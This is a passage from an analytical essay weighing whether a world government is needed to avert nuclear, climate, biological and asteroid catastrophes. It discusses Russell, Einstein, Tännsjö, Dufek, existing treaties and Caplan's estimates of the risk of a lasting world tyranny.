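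Craig thinks that neither side would give up its atomic project without ironclad guarantees about the other. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff considered even a "99% guarantee" against cheating too weak. Stalin also worried about who would be in charge, since only the Americans could have staffed the inspectorate and supplied the forces to invade an offender. Craig infers that only an authoritative world government could have persuaded either state to disarm permanently.

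The episode is good evidence that fear of cheating can defeat a plan that would leave both sides safer. It is weaker evidence that a world government was the answer, since Stalin would presumably have rejected that for the same reasons. The Baruch Plan was also a poor test of what the two states might have agreed to, because, by Craig's own account, the White House had already shelved international control and mainly wanted to avoid blame for its failure.

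### Are states like Hobbes's individuals?

All these proposals rest on an analogy with Thomas Hobbes's 1651 argument that people need a sovereign powerful enough to enforce laws if they are to be safe from one another and prosper by working together. In *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka notes that several writers had applied this argument to nuclear-armed states, and he calls the result the "Nuclear World Government Argument". As Lippincott shows in *Russell's leviathan*, Russell held that every valid argument Hobbes gave for government is also an argument for international government.

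Hobbes did not conclude that states need a world state to cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought rivalry between states much less miserable than rivalry between lawless individuals, because each state protects the work of its own subjects. He also thought that leagues of states could be useful while they lasted. Alexander Wendt, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, answers that missiles able to destroy any country within an hour have made states as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature.

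States are certainly as vulnerable now as Hobbes's individuals, but a state with nuclear submarines can destroy the country that has just destroyed it, whereas a murdered man cannot take revenge. States can therefore punish an attack themselves and have less need of a sovereign to do it. The threat of retaliation does not, however, prevent accidents or deter a leader who does not mind dying.

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American theologian, made a different objection in his 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government". He was not hostile to the goal, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a world federation would need much deeper social ties than the peoples of his time had with one another. Without those ties, he thought, a world government could hold together only by authoritarian means.

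Russell would have accepted the last point. In his book *Power* (1938), which Lippincott quotes, he wrote that "after anarchy, the natural first step is despotism", and he expected one dominant nation to start the process. He thought the despotism would soften once people no longer feared foreign enemies. Niebuhr and Russell both expected a world government founded too early to be harsh, but they disagreed about whether it would stay harsh. National history has examples that support each view. The kings of France made one nation out of many provinces, partly by conquest, while the Soviet Union broke up after seventy years.

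### Eight decades without a nuclear war

*Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*, published by Teaching Social Studies, reports that in January 1946 Einstein called preventing war "a virtual impossibility" while sovereign states had their own armaments. States have kept their armaments and fought many wars with them. But although there is still no world government more than eighty years later, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

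One explanation is that deterrence and treaties were enough. Craig describes how, after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers settled into a relationship in which each could destroy the other. They added modest arms control and tried to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In terms of the table, each state itself imposed the penalty for attack. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, was so confident in deterrence that he expected a world full of nuclear-armed states never to see war.

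The other explanation is luck. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, but he could not have been sure, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Craig, who favours a world state, thinks that nuclear arsenals with no higher authority to control them point to an "eventual nuclear war".

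If the chance of a nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of getting through the past eighty years without one. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent it would have had a 45 per cent chance, and with 0.1 per cent a 92 per cent chance. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5 per cent, but it favours 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by only about two to one. The risk could still be serious, since a steady 1 per cent a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next eighty years.

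If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count the years without one, so the record is weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than about the risk of war. This problem arises only for wars that leave no survivors, and most imaginable nuclear wars would have left people to record them.

Craig's word "eventual" is also justified only if war is more than possible. If the annual risk stays constant, war will come sooner or later. But suppose the risk is 1 per cent a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that. Then the chance that a war ever happens is only about 18 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether states are getting better at managing the danger. We cannot tell from eighty years without such a war, because long runs without one are likely whether the risk is constant or falling.

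Even if humanity was lucky, a world government would not necessarily have been safer. The alternative to eighty years of deterrence was an attempt to unite the world in the late 1940s, when Stalin and Truman were in power, and that attempt would have had its own dangers.

### Tännsjö's turn to despotism

Torbjörn Tännsjö makes a similar argument about the climate. In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, he argues that politicians who want to stay in power must look after their own voters rather than the planet, and that those voters want other countries to make the sacrifices. He expected the 2018 climate conference at Katowice to fail for this reason. Governments agreed there on most of the rules for carrying out the Paris Agreement, but not on the large and immediate emissions cuts he thought necessary.

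In his 2008 book *Global Democracy*, Tännsjö proposed a gradual route to a democratic world government. The United Nations would create a parliamentary assembly. States with safe borders would give up their armies in exchange for guarantees of protection, and would supply forces to the Security Council instead. Over time the world's population would elect the assembly directly, and the assembly would elect a government to replace the Council and command all the armed forces.

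By 2019 Tännsjö considered this plan "overly naïve". He thought it might work in several centuries, but that climate change left no time for it. He did not expect climate damage that built up over decades to bring states together either, because rich countries would probably close their borders and look after themselves. He saw more hope in a sudden shock that nobody could mistake for an ordinary conflict, such as the collapse of the glaciers of West Antarctica.

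Tännsjö's new proposal reverses the order, putting world government before democracy. In the emergency, some global body would seize power. He considers several candidates, including the World Bank, which has money but no soldiers, and settles on the UN Security Council. Its members would conspire as individuals, preferably with their governments' silent approval, and none would use the veto, even if ordered to. He had the idea in 2018, when the Council met at a country house in Sweden and it struck him that the members were "a group of living ordinary persons".

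The new rulers would deal only with climate change, sharing out its costs and settling refugees in habitable countries. No state could secede. Tännsjö expects this despotism to be unstable and its rulers to offer people a vote to gain legitimacy. He thinks a majority of the world need not take part, and cites a survey in which 8 per cent of Egyptians and 16 per cent of Tunisians said they had joined the protests of the Arab Spring. Egypt is an awkward example, because the army removed the country's first freely elected president in 2013, a year after he took office.

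Enforcement is a bigger problem. Tännsjö says that the coup would end the tragedy of the commons, because sovereign states would no longer exist. But he also says that the Council would have no forces of its own at first and would have to "engage mighty member states". Those states would have to go on existing, with their own armies and taxpayers. Each would be better off if another paid for the soldiers and took the casualties, so the tragedy of the commons would return just when the new government most needed help. The task is also broad, since a body that decides where refugees live and who pays for them controls much of what national governments now argue about.

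Tännsjö's evidence of the threat is also less dramatic than his remedy. He cites a World Bank projection that more than 143 million people in three regions could have to move within their own countries by 2050, and a scientific paper on the risk that warming might start to feed on itself. Displacement on that scale would be a disaster, but far short of a global catastrophe. The paper describes "serious disruptions", while Tännsjö writes of the end of civilisation.

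He relies on total utilitarianism to justify imposing heavy burdens on people alive today. On this theory, we should bring about as much happiness as possible, including by creating more happy people. He asks readers to imagine a parent who can have only one of two children. One would have a life barely worth living and would be the last person ever. The other would be very happy and have many generations of happy descendants. Choosing the first child seems wrong, even though nobody would have a complaint, and he thinks total utilitarianism explains why.

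But many less demanding views explain it too, such as the view that a good future for humanity has some value. That view does not commit anyone to maximising the number of happy people almost regardless of what else is lost. Tännsjö accepts that his theory implies the "repugnant conclusion", that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. His argument also requires future people to be happy on balance, which he admits is "highly speculative". And if future generations count for as much as he thinks, a botched coup that led to extinction would be as enormous a loss as the warming it was meant to stop.

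### The road to a world state

The main difficulty, as Tännsjö acknowledges, is that the facts that would make a world government useful also make it hard to create. A government will not give up its army until it is confident that the others are doing the same, and the authority that could give it this confidence does not exist yet. The founders are still trying to create the penalty in the second table, so the first table describes their situation while they negotiate.

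According to Craig, Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist theorist of international relations, had decided by 1960 that only a world state could reliably prevent nuclear war. But Morgenthau also saw that neither superpower would create something stronger than itself while they were competing for power. The remaining options were for the West to give in, or to conquer the Soviet Union and unite the world by force. He found both unacceptable and settled for negotiation and arms control. The end of the Cold War has not removed the obstacle. Craig thinks the United States would obviously refuse to disarm today if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the new world authority.

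One way around the problem is to start with the states willing to join. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (Blitz 2002) describes Einstein's version, in which the Soviets would be invited to join and, if they refused, the others would go ahead while still trying to bring them in. But states outside such a union may see it as a threat. When an American group proposed a federation of democracies in 1949, the Soviet leadership condemned it as an attempt to strengthen the camp against them. Craig adds that a partial union would have to stay armed against the nuclear states outside it, which would leave the world much as it is now.

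In a 1947 passage reprinted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein says that no member of his proposed world government should have the right to secede, and he acknowledges that this creates a risk of civil war. He was sure that world government would come eventually, and thought the real question was "how much it is to be permitted to cost". Russell had expected only "occasional brief revolts that would be easily quelled". That assumes the rebels have no nuclear weapons. If they had hidden some, or seized a base that held them, the civil war could become the nuclear war that the world state was supposed to prevent.

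Russell proposed solving the problem with threats. In the August 1945 article he suggested that the Americans could use their temporary monopoly of the bomb to force disarmament on everyone except themselves and their close allies, even if "one or two wars were necessary". In December 1947 he proposed an alliance so powerful that it could tell the Soviet Union to join or face war. He was inclined to think that the Soviets would give in.

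Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, defends Russell against the charge that he simply wanted to bomb Russia. Perkins distinguishes calling for war from threatening it, and a threat one expects to succeed from a threat one expects to have to carry out. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly recommended only a threat that he expected to succeed. But in May 1948 he wrote privately to Walter Marseille that he still supported the threat, and added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

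Russell's later statements about this were confusing. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". When the BBC asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated one, he answered that it was "entirely true, and I don't repent of it", but added that he had not advocated a nuclear war and had thought the Russians would probably yield. In his autobiography he blamed the earlier denial on a faulty memory. Perkins thinks the denial was accurate if Russell was referring to an unprovoked attack, but does not believe Russell had simply forgotten his threats, because Russell had admitted to them in print in 1951. Perkins suspects Russell wanted to divert attention from the letter to Marseille.

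Expecting the threat to succeed makes Russell's motives better but doesn't change the policy. As he conceded in 1959, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called." There was reason at the time to think the Soviets might call it, since they blockaded Berlin in 1948 when the Americans had the atomic bomb and they did not. By Lippincott's account, Russell came to think that the war might kill about 500 million people and set European civilisation back five centuries, but still considered it worth fighting if the Soviets would not give way. Those deaths would have been a fifth of the world's roughly 2.5 billion people, so a war fought to prevent a global catastrophe would have met Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for one.

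Russell accepted this because he thought the only alternatives were a worse war later or submission to Stalin. Perkins points out that he had underestimated the possibility of peaceful coexistence, which Russell came to support a few years after the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. In 1952, according to *Russell's View of Life Without World Government*, he still held that only a world government with a monopoly of the more serious weapons could make peace secure.

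Tännsjö's coup looks gentler, but it could end the same way. In his 2023 book *From Despotism to Democracy*, he accepts the objection that no state has ever come into being without violence, and describes his route as at most something to hope for. All five permanent members of the Security Council have nuclear weapons. If one of their governments disowned its ambassador after the coup and kept its missiles, the new rulers could either leave that country alone, and so not govern the world, or try to subdue it.

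## Whether a world government would work and whether less would do

Even if nations could found a common government without a war, advocates would still have to defend the success premise, that it would remove the threat, and the necessity premise, that nothing less would. Even if both premises are true, they do not show how much protection a world government would add to what lesser measures provide.

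### Protection beyond the best lesser measure

Suppose the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 20 per cent if states carry on as they are, 6 per cent under a world government, and 9 per cent under the best set of treaties, inspections and defences that states might realistically adopt. A world government would then lower the risk by 14 percentage points, but the lesser measures would achieve 11 of those without states giving up their independence. Only the remaining 3 points count towards justifying the loss of independence.

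If any risk below 7 per cent is tolerable, both premises are true in this example, because only the world government brings the risk below that level. Yet it gives little more protection than lesser measures do. If a world government instead lowered the risk from 20 to 12 per cent, and lesser measures lowered it only to 19, the success premise would be false, because even a world government would not bring the risk below 7 per cent. But it would reduce the risk by 7 percentage points more than lesser measures would.

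A comparison of world government with lesser remedies is fair only if it is equally realistic about both. Advocates make their case too easy when they compare an imagined world government, with honest officials and obedient provinces, with the United Nations as it is today. Critics make the same mistake when they compare a treaty that every state keeps with a world government as clumsy as real governments are.

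### How much a world government would reduce the danger

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that political unity would make humanity much safer. They defend the view that extinction risk is unusually high now and will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. They expect it to fall because they think a world system of governance is likely to emerge.

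Advocates of world government find support in three rival schools of international relations. Some realists, who think states care above all about security, argue that nuclear weapons let even small states destroy large ones, which gives every state a reason to submit to a common power. Wendt, a constructivist, argues that people and states want others to recognise them as equals, that only a world state can guarantee this, and that one will probably exist within about 200 years. Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to tie states together until war between them is practically impossible, as it now is within the European Union.

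Such a system would make war between great powers less likely, and Jebari and Adler think only such a war would use enough weapons to threaten extinction. It would also end the arms races in which governments neglect safety. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. The system could also tax states that left the work of preventing catastrophes to others, and could free some of the 2.4 trillion dollars that the world spent on its armed forces in 2023.

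All of this is plausible, but part of the conclusion follows from the definition alone. Jebari and Adler define a world system of governance as a set of institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have authority that its members regard as legitimate, and greatly ease cooperation. Any institutions that fit this definition would help, but it is much less clear that the ones people actually set up would fit it. Jebari and Adler also concede that the size of the reduction is "difficult to predict".

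Their definition also covers everything from a voluntary union of sovereign states to a centralised world state, and they consider these quite similar as ways of reducing extinction risk. This is a problem for advocates of world government, because if a union like the European Union would protect humanity about as well as a world state, a world state would add almost no protection. Deudney, one of the realists they discuss, opposes a single world state. He prefers an arrangement in which nobody can use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agree.

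The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would help much. A national government has reason to protect only its own citizens, and Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, so a world government would have roughly twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government has. Thorstad thinks this difference is too small to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system would help by ending the rivalry between states, whatever its leaders cared about. This is a good answer for nuclear war and arms races, but not for a laboratory accident unrelated to rivalry, where the outcome depends on the government's competence. A common government does not guarantee competence. In the spring of 2020, American states bid against one another for masks and ventilators, although they had shared a federal government for more than two centuries.

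The argument also depends on war between states not being replaced by civil war within the world state. *Democracy In A Globalized World* (2014) reports that the political scientist Karl Deutsch and his associates concluded in 1957 that a single state is neither necessary nor sufficient for peace. The United States and Canada live in peace without a common government, while the American Civil War killed more Americans than any foreign war has. Jebari and Adler discount insurgencies as too small to cause extinction, but a rebellion by a former great power that had kept its missiles would not be small.

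Koenig-Archibugi has tried to test the fear that a world democracy would collapse. In Democracy Without Borders' *A democratic global polity is more feasible and desirable than many think*, he describes training a machine-learning model on decades of data from nearly two hundred countries to predict whether a country's democracy will survive, based on features such as its ethnic diversity and economic inequality. He then applied the model to the whole world as if it were one country. The model estimated that a democratic world state would be about as likely to stay democratic as the average country that has been a democracy at some point since 1900.

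This is useful evidence against the claim that the world is too diverse for democracy. It is weaker evidence about civil war, because the model predicts whether democracy survives, and no country in the data had provinces with their own nuclear weapons. Koenig-Archibugi rules out uniting the world by force, since nine states have nuclear weapons and their resistance would be insurmountable. A world government that later tried to force one of them to obey would meet the same resistance, unless it had already disarmed them all.

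A world state might also come too late. Jebari and Adler cite Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, the chance of such a disaster within the 200 years Wendt allows for a world state to form would be about 31 per cent. Humanity would have to survive those two centuries with lesser measures. Jebari and Adler also infer that a world system would come within centuries rather than millennia, partly from the growth of international institutions over the past fifty years. Tanyi observed after Brexit and Donald Trump's first election that this growth had stopped or at least stalled.

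### Asteroids and the case for a single authority

In *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, the political theorist Pavel Dufek (2019) considers a single danger, asteroids. Other contributors to the same book had proposed that a network of states and agencies, without a world government, should defend the Earth against them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. Dufek replies that this would not work, and that anyone who wants such a defence has to accept a world state. He takes no position on whether a world state is desirable.

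He reasons that a shield against asteroids protects every country, including those that have not paid for it, so each state has an incentive to leave the cost to others. Secure funding would therefore require some kind of global tax, and collecting it would require an authority that can punish those who refuse to pay. International bodies also issue overlapping and conflicting rules, and somebody would have to settle the conflicts before anyone launched a nuclear weapon. Finally, if survival takes priority over every other goal, whoever decides what survival requires will set limits on all other policies and is in effect a world sovereign.

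The argument from free-riding to a global tax is doubtful for asteroid defence, because one willing country may be able to provide it. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, for a few hundred million dollars and without a global tax. Dufek considers whether only some states might pay, but worries that they would stop once they saw others avoid paying without penalty. This worry is serious for carbon emissions, where success depends on most large countries, but less so for asteroids if a rich country would rather pay the whole bill than be hit.

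His point about control is stronger. A device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also push one towards it. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued that without global institutions that create trust, a deflection system would increase the risk of extinction. But a joint body that controlled a few such devices would be a lesser measure than a world government, because it would not need power over trade, schools or armies.

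Dufek also assumes that a world state would protect people more reliably than separate states do. He worries that a populist leader might call the project a waste of money and cut it. Today, other countries could carry on, but if such a leader won a world election, the cut would leave everyone unprotected. Research he cites on bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the UN Secretariat found that international organisations drift from their founders' aims and fall into routine and tunnel vision. This is a good reason to be cautious about global agencies, but the departments of a world government would also be bureaucracies, and larger ones.

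### Two treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best evidence that states can deal with a global danger without a government above them. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) notes that every country eventually signed it. Governments phased out CFCs and then the chemicals that first replaced them. In 2016 they agreed to cut a third group, HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. According to a 2022 scientific assessment, that cut avoids 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of warming by 2100.

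The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The UN's weather agency, WMO (2026), reports that the Antarctic ozone hole of 2025 was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, a deficit over a quarter smaller than the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but the American agency NOAA (2026) attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that leaks of these chemicals, together with space debris, could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

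The treaty worked partly because it changed states' incentives. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. The treaty also had an easier task than a climate treaty, because few companies made CFCs and industry could find substitutes. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. Such corrections depend on measurement, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

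The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a worse record. It has 189 parties but no independent body of inspectors (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). The Soviet Union was a party while it ran its secret weapons programme, and the anthrax accident happened four years after the ban took effect. States are still negotiating about verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after a session in August 2026, the working group had five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations for a review conference in 2027.

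UN Secretary-General António Guterres credits the Biological Weapons Convention with helping to prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). How much the convention helped is hard to know, because governments had other reasons to avoid weapons that might infect their own people. Guterres also warns that nobody can verify compliance and that artificial intelligence and biotechnology are making such weapons easier to develop.

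The Soviet programme shows that a great power could break an uninspected ban in secret. It does not show that only a world government could have stopped it, because the convention never had inspectors. Inspectors would have missed some things, since equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, but so would inspectors working for a world government. A world government would add the power to force its way into a laboratory when local authorities refused entry, and in this case it would have had to use that power against the Soviet Union.

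### What narrower measures cover

Controls on materials and services work best when a weapon requires something rare, such as enriched uranium, or something that only a few firms sell, such as made-to-order DNA. They do little against a state that can make the ingredients itself, and they work badly if one country keeps selling to anybody. Such controls are also hard to agree on, as NTI found at the August session, where some governments wanted easier access to biological materials for peaceful research and others insisted on their right to refuse exports.

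Defensive technology avoids much of this difficulty. A country that installs better air filters or stores protective masks makes its own people safer whatever other governments do, and it does not need to know who might attack or with which germ. The same equipment helps against natural pandemics. But filters do not stop missiles or slow global warming, and a vaccine that takes months to make may arrive too late.

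Neither measure is much use against an invention that nobody has thought of yet. Ćirković proposes to look for such inventions in advance by mapping possible technologies and how each depends on others, like the "tech tree" in strategy games. Researchers would work out which techniques known physics allows, combine expert surveys, patent records and computer models to estimate how people might reach them, and mark the dangerous branches. Governments could then avoid those branches. He compares the task to finding a fault among a car's thousands of parts, which looks hopeless to the owner but which a good mechanic can do with a rough mental map of what each group of parts does.

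A mechanic, however, has seen many cars break down, while nobody has seen a civilisation destroyed by its own inventions. Ćirković admits that critics may find the space of technologies too complex to map. He replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as Orville Wright was when he said that no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. But experts have also overlooked what was possible, as Rutherford did with nuclear energy. Publishing a map would also show malicious readers where to look, and other countries would find it difficult to trust a map that was kept secret. Even a perfect map would not stop anyone, so Ćirković sensibly offers it as an addition to Bostrom's proposals.

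An agency with one task and its own inspectors can find activities that need large, visible sites, such as enriching uranium. *International functionalism and democracy* sets out the reasoning behind such agencies, which is that institutions work best when their powers fit their function, though they will still face political conflict. The weak point is usually the response to what inspectors find. In the early 1990s, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. The country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

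A single-purpose fund could also do some of the work that Tännsjö wants to give to his despots. Tanyi describes a proposal by the philosopher Joachim Wündisch for a fund that would compensate people in kind for territory lost to climate change, and which would not need a world government. The fund would help the victims but would not prevent the warming.

In *Does Global Democracy Require a World State?*, the political theorist Eva Erman (2019) separates making decisions from carrying them out, enforcing them and evaluating them, and asks which of these tasks need a body above the states. Although she is writing about democracy, her answer also matters for the argument from catastrophe. She concludes that global democracy would require legislatures above the states, and perhaps courts. Whether it would also require an executive is "an empirical question".

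The European Union works roughly like this. It makes laws that take precedence over national ones and leaves most of the enforcement to its members. For a problem like climate change, where states mainly need common rules and some confidence that others are following them, a world legislature might achieve a lot. It would be weakest against a powerful government that ignored the law. Dufek asks what use a parliament is without an executive, and Ulaş (2016), in *Doing things by halves*, calls proposals for something between separate states and a world state "an unprofitable mix". The European example suggests that such arrangements can last, though its members no longer expect to fight one another.

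### One gap can be enough

Defenders of world government can accept that each of these measures would help and still reject the whole set. Bostrom gave little weight to partial measures because attackers look for whatever way is still open. Suppose there are ten ways to start a plague that would devastate civilisation, and lesser measures completely block nine of them. The danger would fall by 90 per cent if attackers picked a way at random and never tried another, but it would hardly fall at all if they could find the tenth.

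Adding more measures may not solve the problem, because they may all fail for the same reason. If three defences each miss one attack in five and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 125 gets past all three. But if they all miss the same attacks, one in five gets through. A country that refuses to license its laboratories, inspect them or report outbreaks could make all these measures fail together.

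Failure might also be impossible to correct. Governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol several times because the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for them to learn from their mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern advocates of world government have generally favoured gradual reforms of this sort. But if a single release of a plague killed billions, it would be too late to try again, so states cannot simply try lesser measures first and form a world government if those fail.

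This reply is strong when an attacker is searching for a gap and needs to find only one. It is weaker for asteroids and accidents, which do not seek out the weakest defence, so blocking nine causes out of ten removes most of the danger. States can also find some gaps without suffering a catastrophe. For example, a government could place fake orders for dangerous DNA and see which companies would fill them.

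The same test applies to a world government. If the remaining gap is a method of attack that nobody has thought of, its officials will not have thought of it either. A world government would help most when everyone knows what the gap is and a state is keeping it open. If that state is a small country whose companies sell DNA to anyone, other states could probably close the gap with trade restrictions, as they did with CFCs. If it is a nuclear power, trade restrictions may not be enough, and a world government would help only if it could make that power obey without starting a nuclear war.

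## Whether a world government could itself be the catastrophe

A government strong enough to disarm a nuclear power would also be strong enough to oppress everyone else. If it did so and nobody could remove it, it might do more lasting harm than the threat that had justified it.

### Kant's "soulless despotism"

Kant expected a universal monarchy to decay because he thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range. It would become a "soulless despotism" that crushed "the germs of goodness" and then lapsed into anarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he feared both that such a government would be all-powerful and that it would be powerless. These fears are compatible because a distant ruler whose laws people ignore may turn to soldiers, and when the soldiers lose control, the empire falls apart.

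Kant was writing about a monarchy in which one power has overruled and absorbed the other nations. His ideal was a world republic, in which everyone would be free and equal under one law, although he didn't think it achievable in his own day. His argument therefore counts more against a world government that a superpower imposes than against one that states agree to found.

Rawls applied the objection more widely. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he followed Kant in thinking that any unified world regime would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire. He offered little support for this beyond citing Kant and other eighteenth-century writers.

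In *Global Democracy and the Resort to Despotism*, Tännsjö replies that Kant may be right about some laws, but that a world government should then not legislate on those subjects. It could deal only with problems that no state can solve, such as global warming, where a law that covers only part of the world is not enough. He also thinks it "obscene" to give up, for the sake of a principle, something that might save humanity.

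This is a better answer to the worry about weak laws than to the worry about despotism. A short list of subjects can still cover a great deal of life. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point in "The Totalitarian Threat", in Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), where he argues that a world environmental agency with enough power to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect the whole economy. A list of permitted subjects also restrains rulers only if somebody can stop them from ignoring it, which is hard when they command all the armed forces. And people who fear a world tyranny need not be putting a principle above human survival, since they may think the tyranny would be as bad as the disaster.

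### Life without other countries

A world government could have courts, elections and a free press, as many national governments do, but no neighbouring states would be left to limit the harm it did.

If a party or a security service seizes control of a government, it will probably try to control the courts and newspapers first, so its opponents may need help from abroad. Caplan notes that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and that only a crushing military defeat removed the Nazis. If a faction captured a world government, no foreign army would exist to defeat it.

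People under a world government would also have no other country to flee to. Einstein escaped the Nazis by settling in the United States in 1933. Being able to leave also protects those who stay, because a government that wants to keep its workers and capital has a reason to treat people tolerably. East Germany lost so many people to the West that it built a wall to stop others from leaving.

Separate countries also try different policies, which makes it easier to see which ones work. After Mao's Great Leap Forward starved about 30 million people, his successors could compare his results with those of more prosperous countries nearby. Under a world government with one farm policy, reformers would have had to argue from theory.

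The last danger is that one mistake would reach everyone. Suppose the world has 200 states of equal population, each with a 5 per cent chance in a given century of adopting a policy that ruins its people. On average ten states are ruined, and the other 190 can send food and take in refugees. If a world government has the same 5 per cent chance, the expected number of victims is the same, but either nobody suffers or everybody does. The chance that ruin reaches at least 15 per cent of humanity is one in twenty under a world government, compared with less than one in a million under separate states whose mistakes are unrelated. In practice states copy one another's mistakes, so the real difference is smaller.

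### Why totalitarian regimes ended

Harm on this scale would be a catastrophe even if it lasted only a few years. To be an existential catastrophe, it would probably have to last much longer, and the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Caplan asks whether they were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

He defines a totalitarian regime as one that tries to remake human nature. It has an official ideology that covers everything and a single party that rules by terror and controls the army, the economy and the means of communication. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

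Caplan concludes that totalitarianism in the Soviet Union and China ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, not because of its bad results. Stalin and Mao were secure in power while they were starving millions, and reform came later, when conditions were better. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands. Gorbachev's reforms then got out of his control, and the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan thinks a more ruthless party could have preserved totalitarianism by considering only hardliners for the top job.

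He suspects that successors lost faith largely because they could see other countries. Soviet officials knew that people in the West were richer and happier, and the most senior officials were the most likely to have visited. A regime can prevent such comparisons by isolating itself, as Albania did, but it then stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk.

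A totalitarian world government would not have to choose between isolation and progress, because its officials would have no better society to compare with their own and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive. Caplan points out that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that requires rulers to identify dangerous changes.

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would do much to make such a regime permanent, because the secret police managed well enough without it. The people who ended totalitarianism were sceptics inside the party who kept their doubts to themselves, and he does not expect cameras to find them. This may be too optimistic, since under a system like Bostrom's Panopticon, party members would wear recording devices too, and a sceptic could not safely confide in anyone.

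Caplan is more worried about technologies that would solve the problem of succession. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify officials likely to have doubts. Drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. He thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them healthy forever.

Artificial intelligence could have a similar effect. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI could make a world constitution last. People who uphold a constitution change their minds and retire, and their successors interpret it differently. Software that interpreted and enforced the constitution could stay the same for generations. That would be welcome if the constitution were good, but even well-meaning founders make mistakes, and a constitution that nobody could reinterpret or amend would preserve them.

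North Korea doesn't fit Caplan's account well. Its richer and freer neighbours have not overthrown it in decades, partly because it has a powerful ally and now has nuclear weapons. This suggests that outside rivals are less of a safeguard than he supposes. But the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice without a liberal reformer emerging, so a regime may be able to solve the problem of succession without new technology. That makes a world dictatorship look more dangerous, because it could use the same method.

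### Caplan's estimates

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also says how the estimate would change under various assumptions.

| Assumption | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
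| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan calls these estimates guesswork and says that nobody has definitive numbers. There have been few totalitarian regimes and no world governments, and he treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. He gives numbers because they make disagreements clearer, since two people who both call a risk "serious" may have very different probabilities in mind.

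He thinks a lasting world tyranny is 250 times as likely under a single world government as it is if the number of countries does not fall. His estimates also imply that he gives a world government at most a 20 per cent chance, because he puts the risk of tyranny at 25 per cent with a single government and 5 per cent overall.

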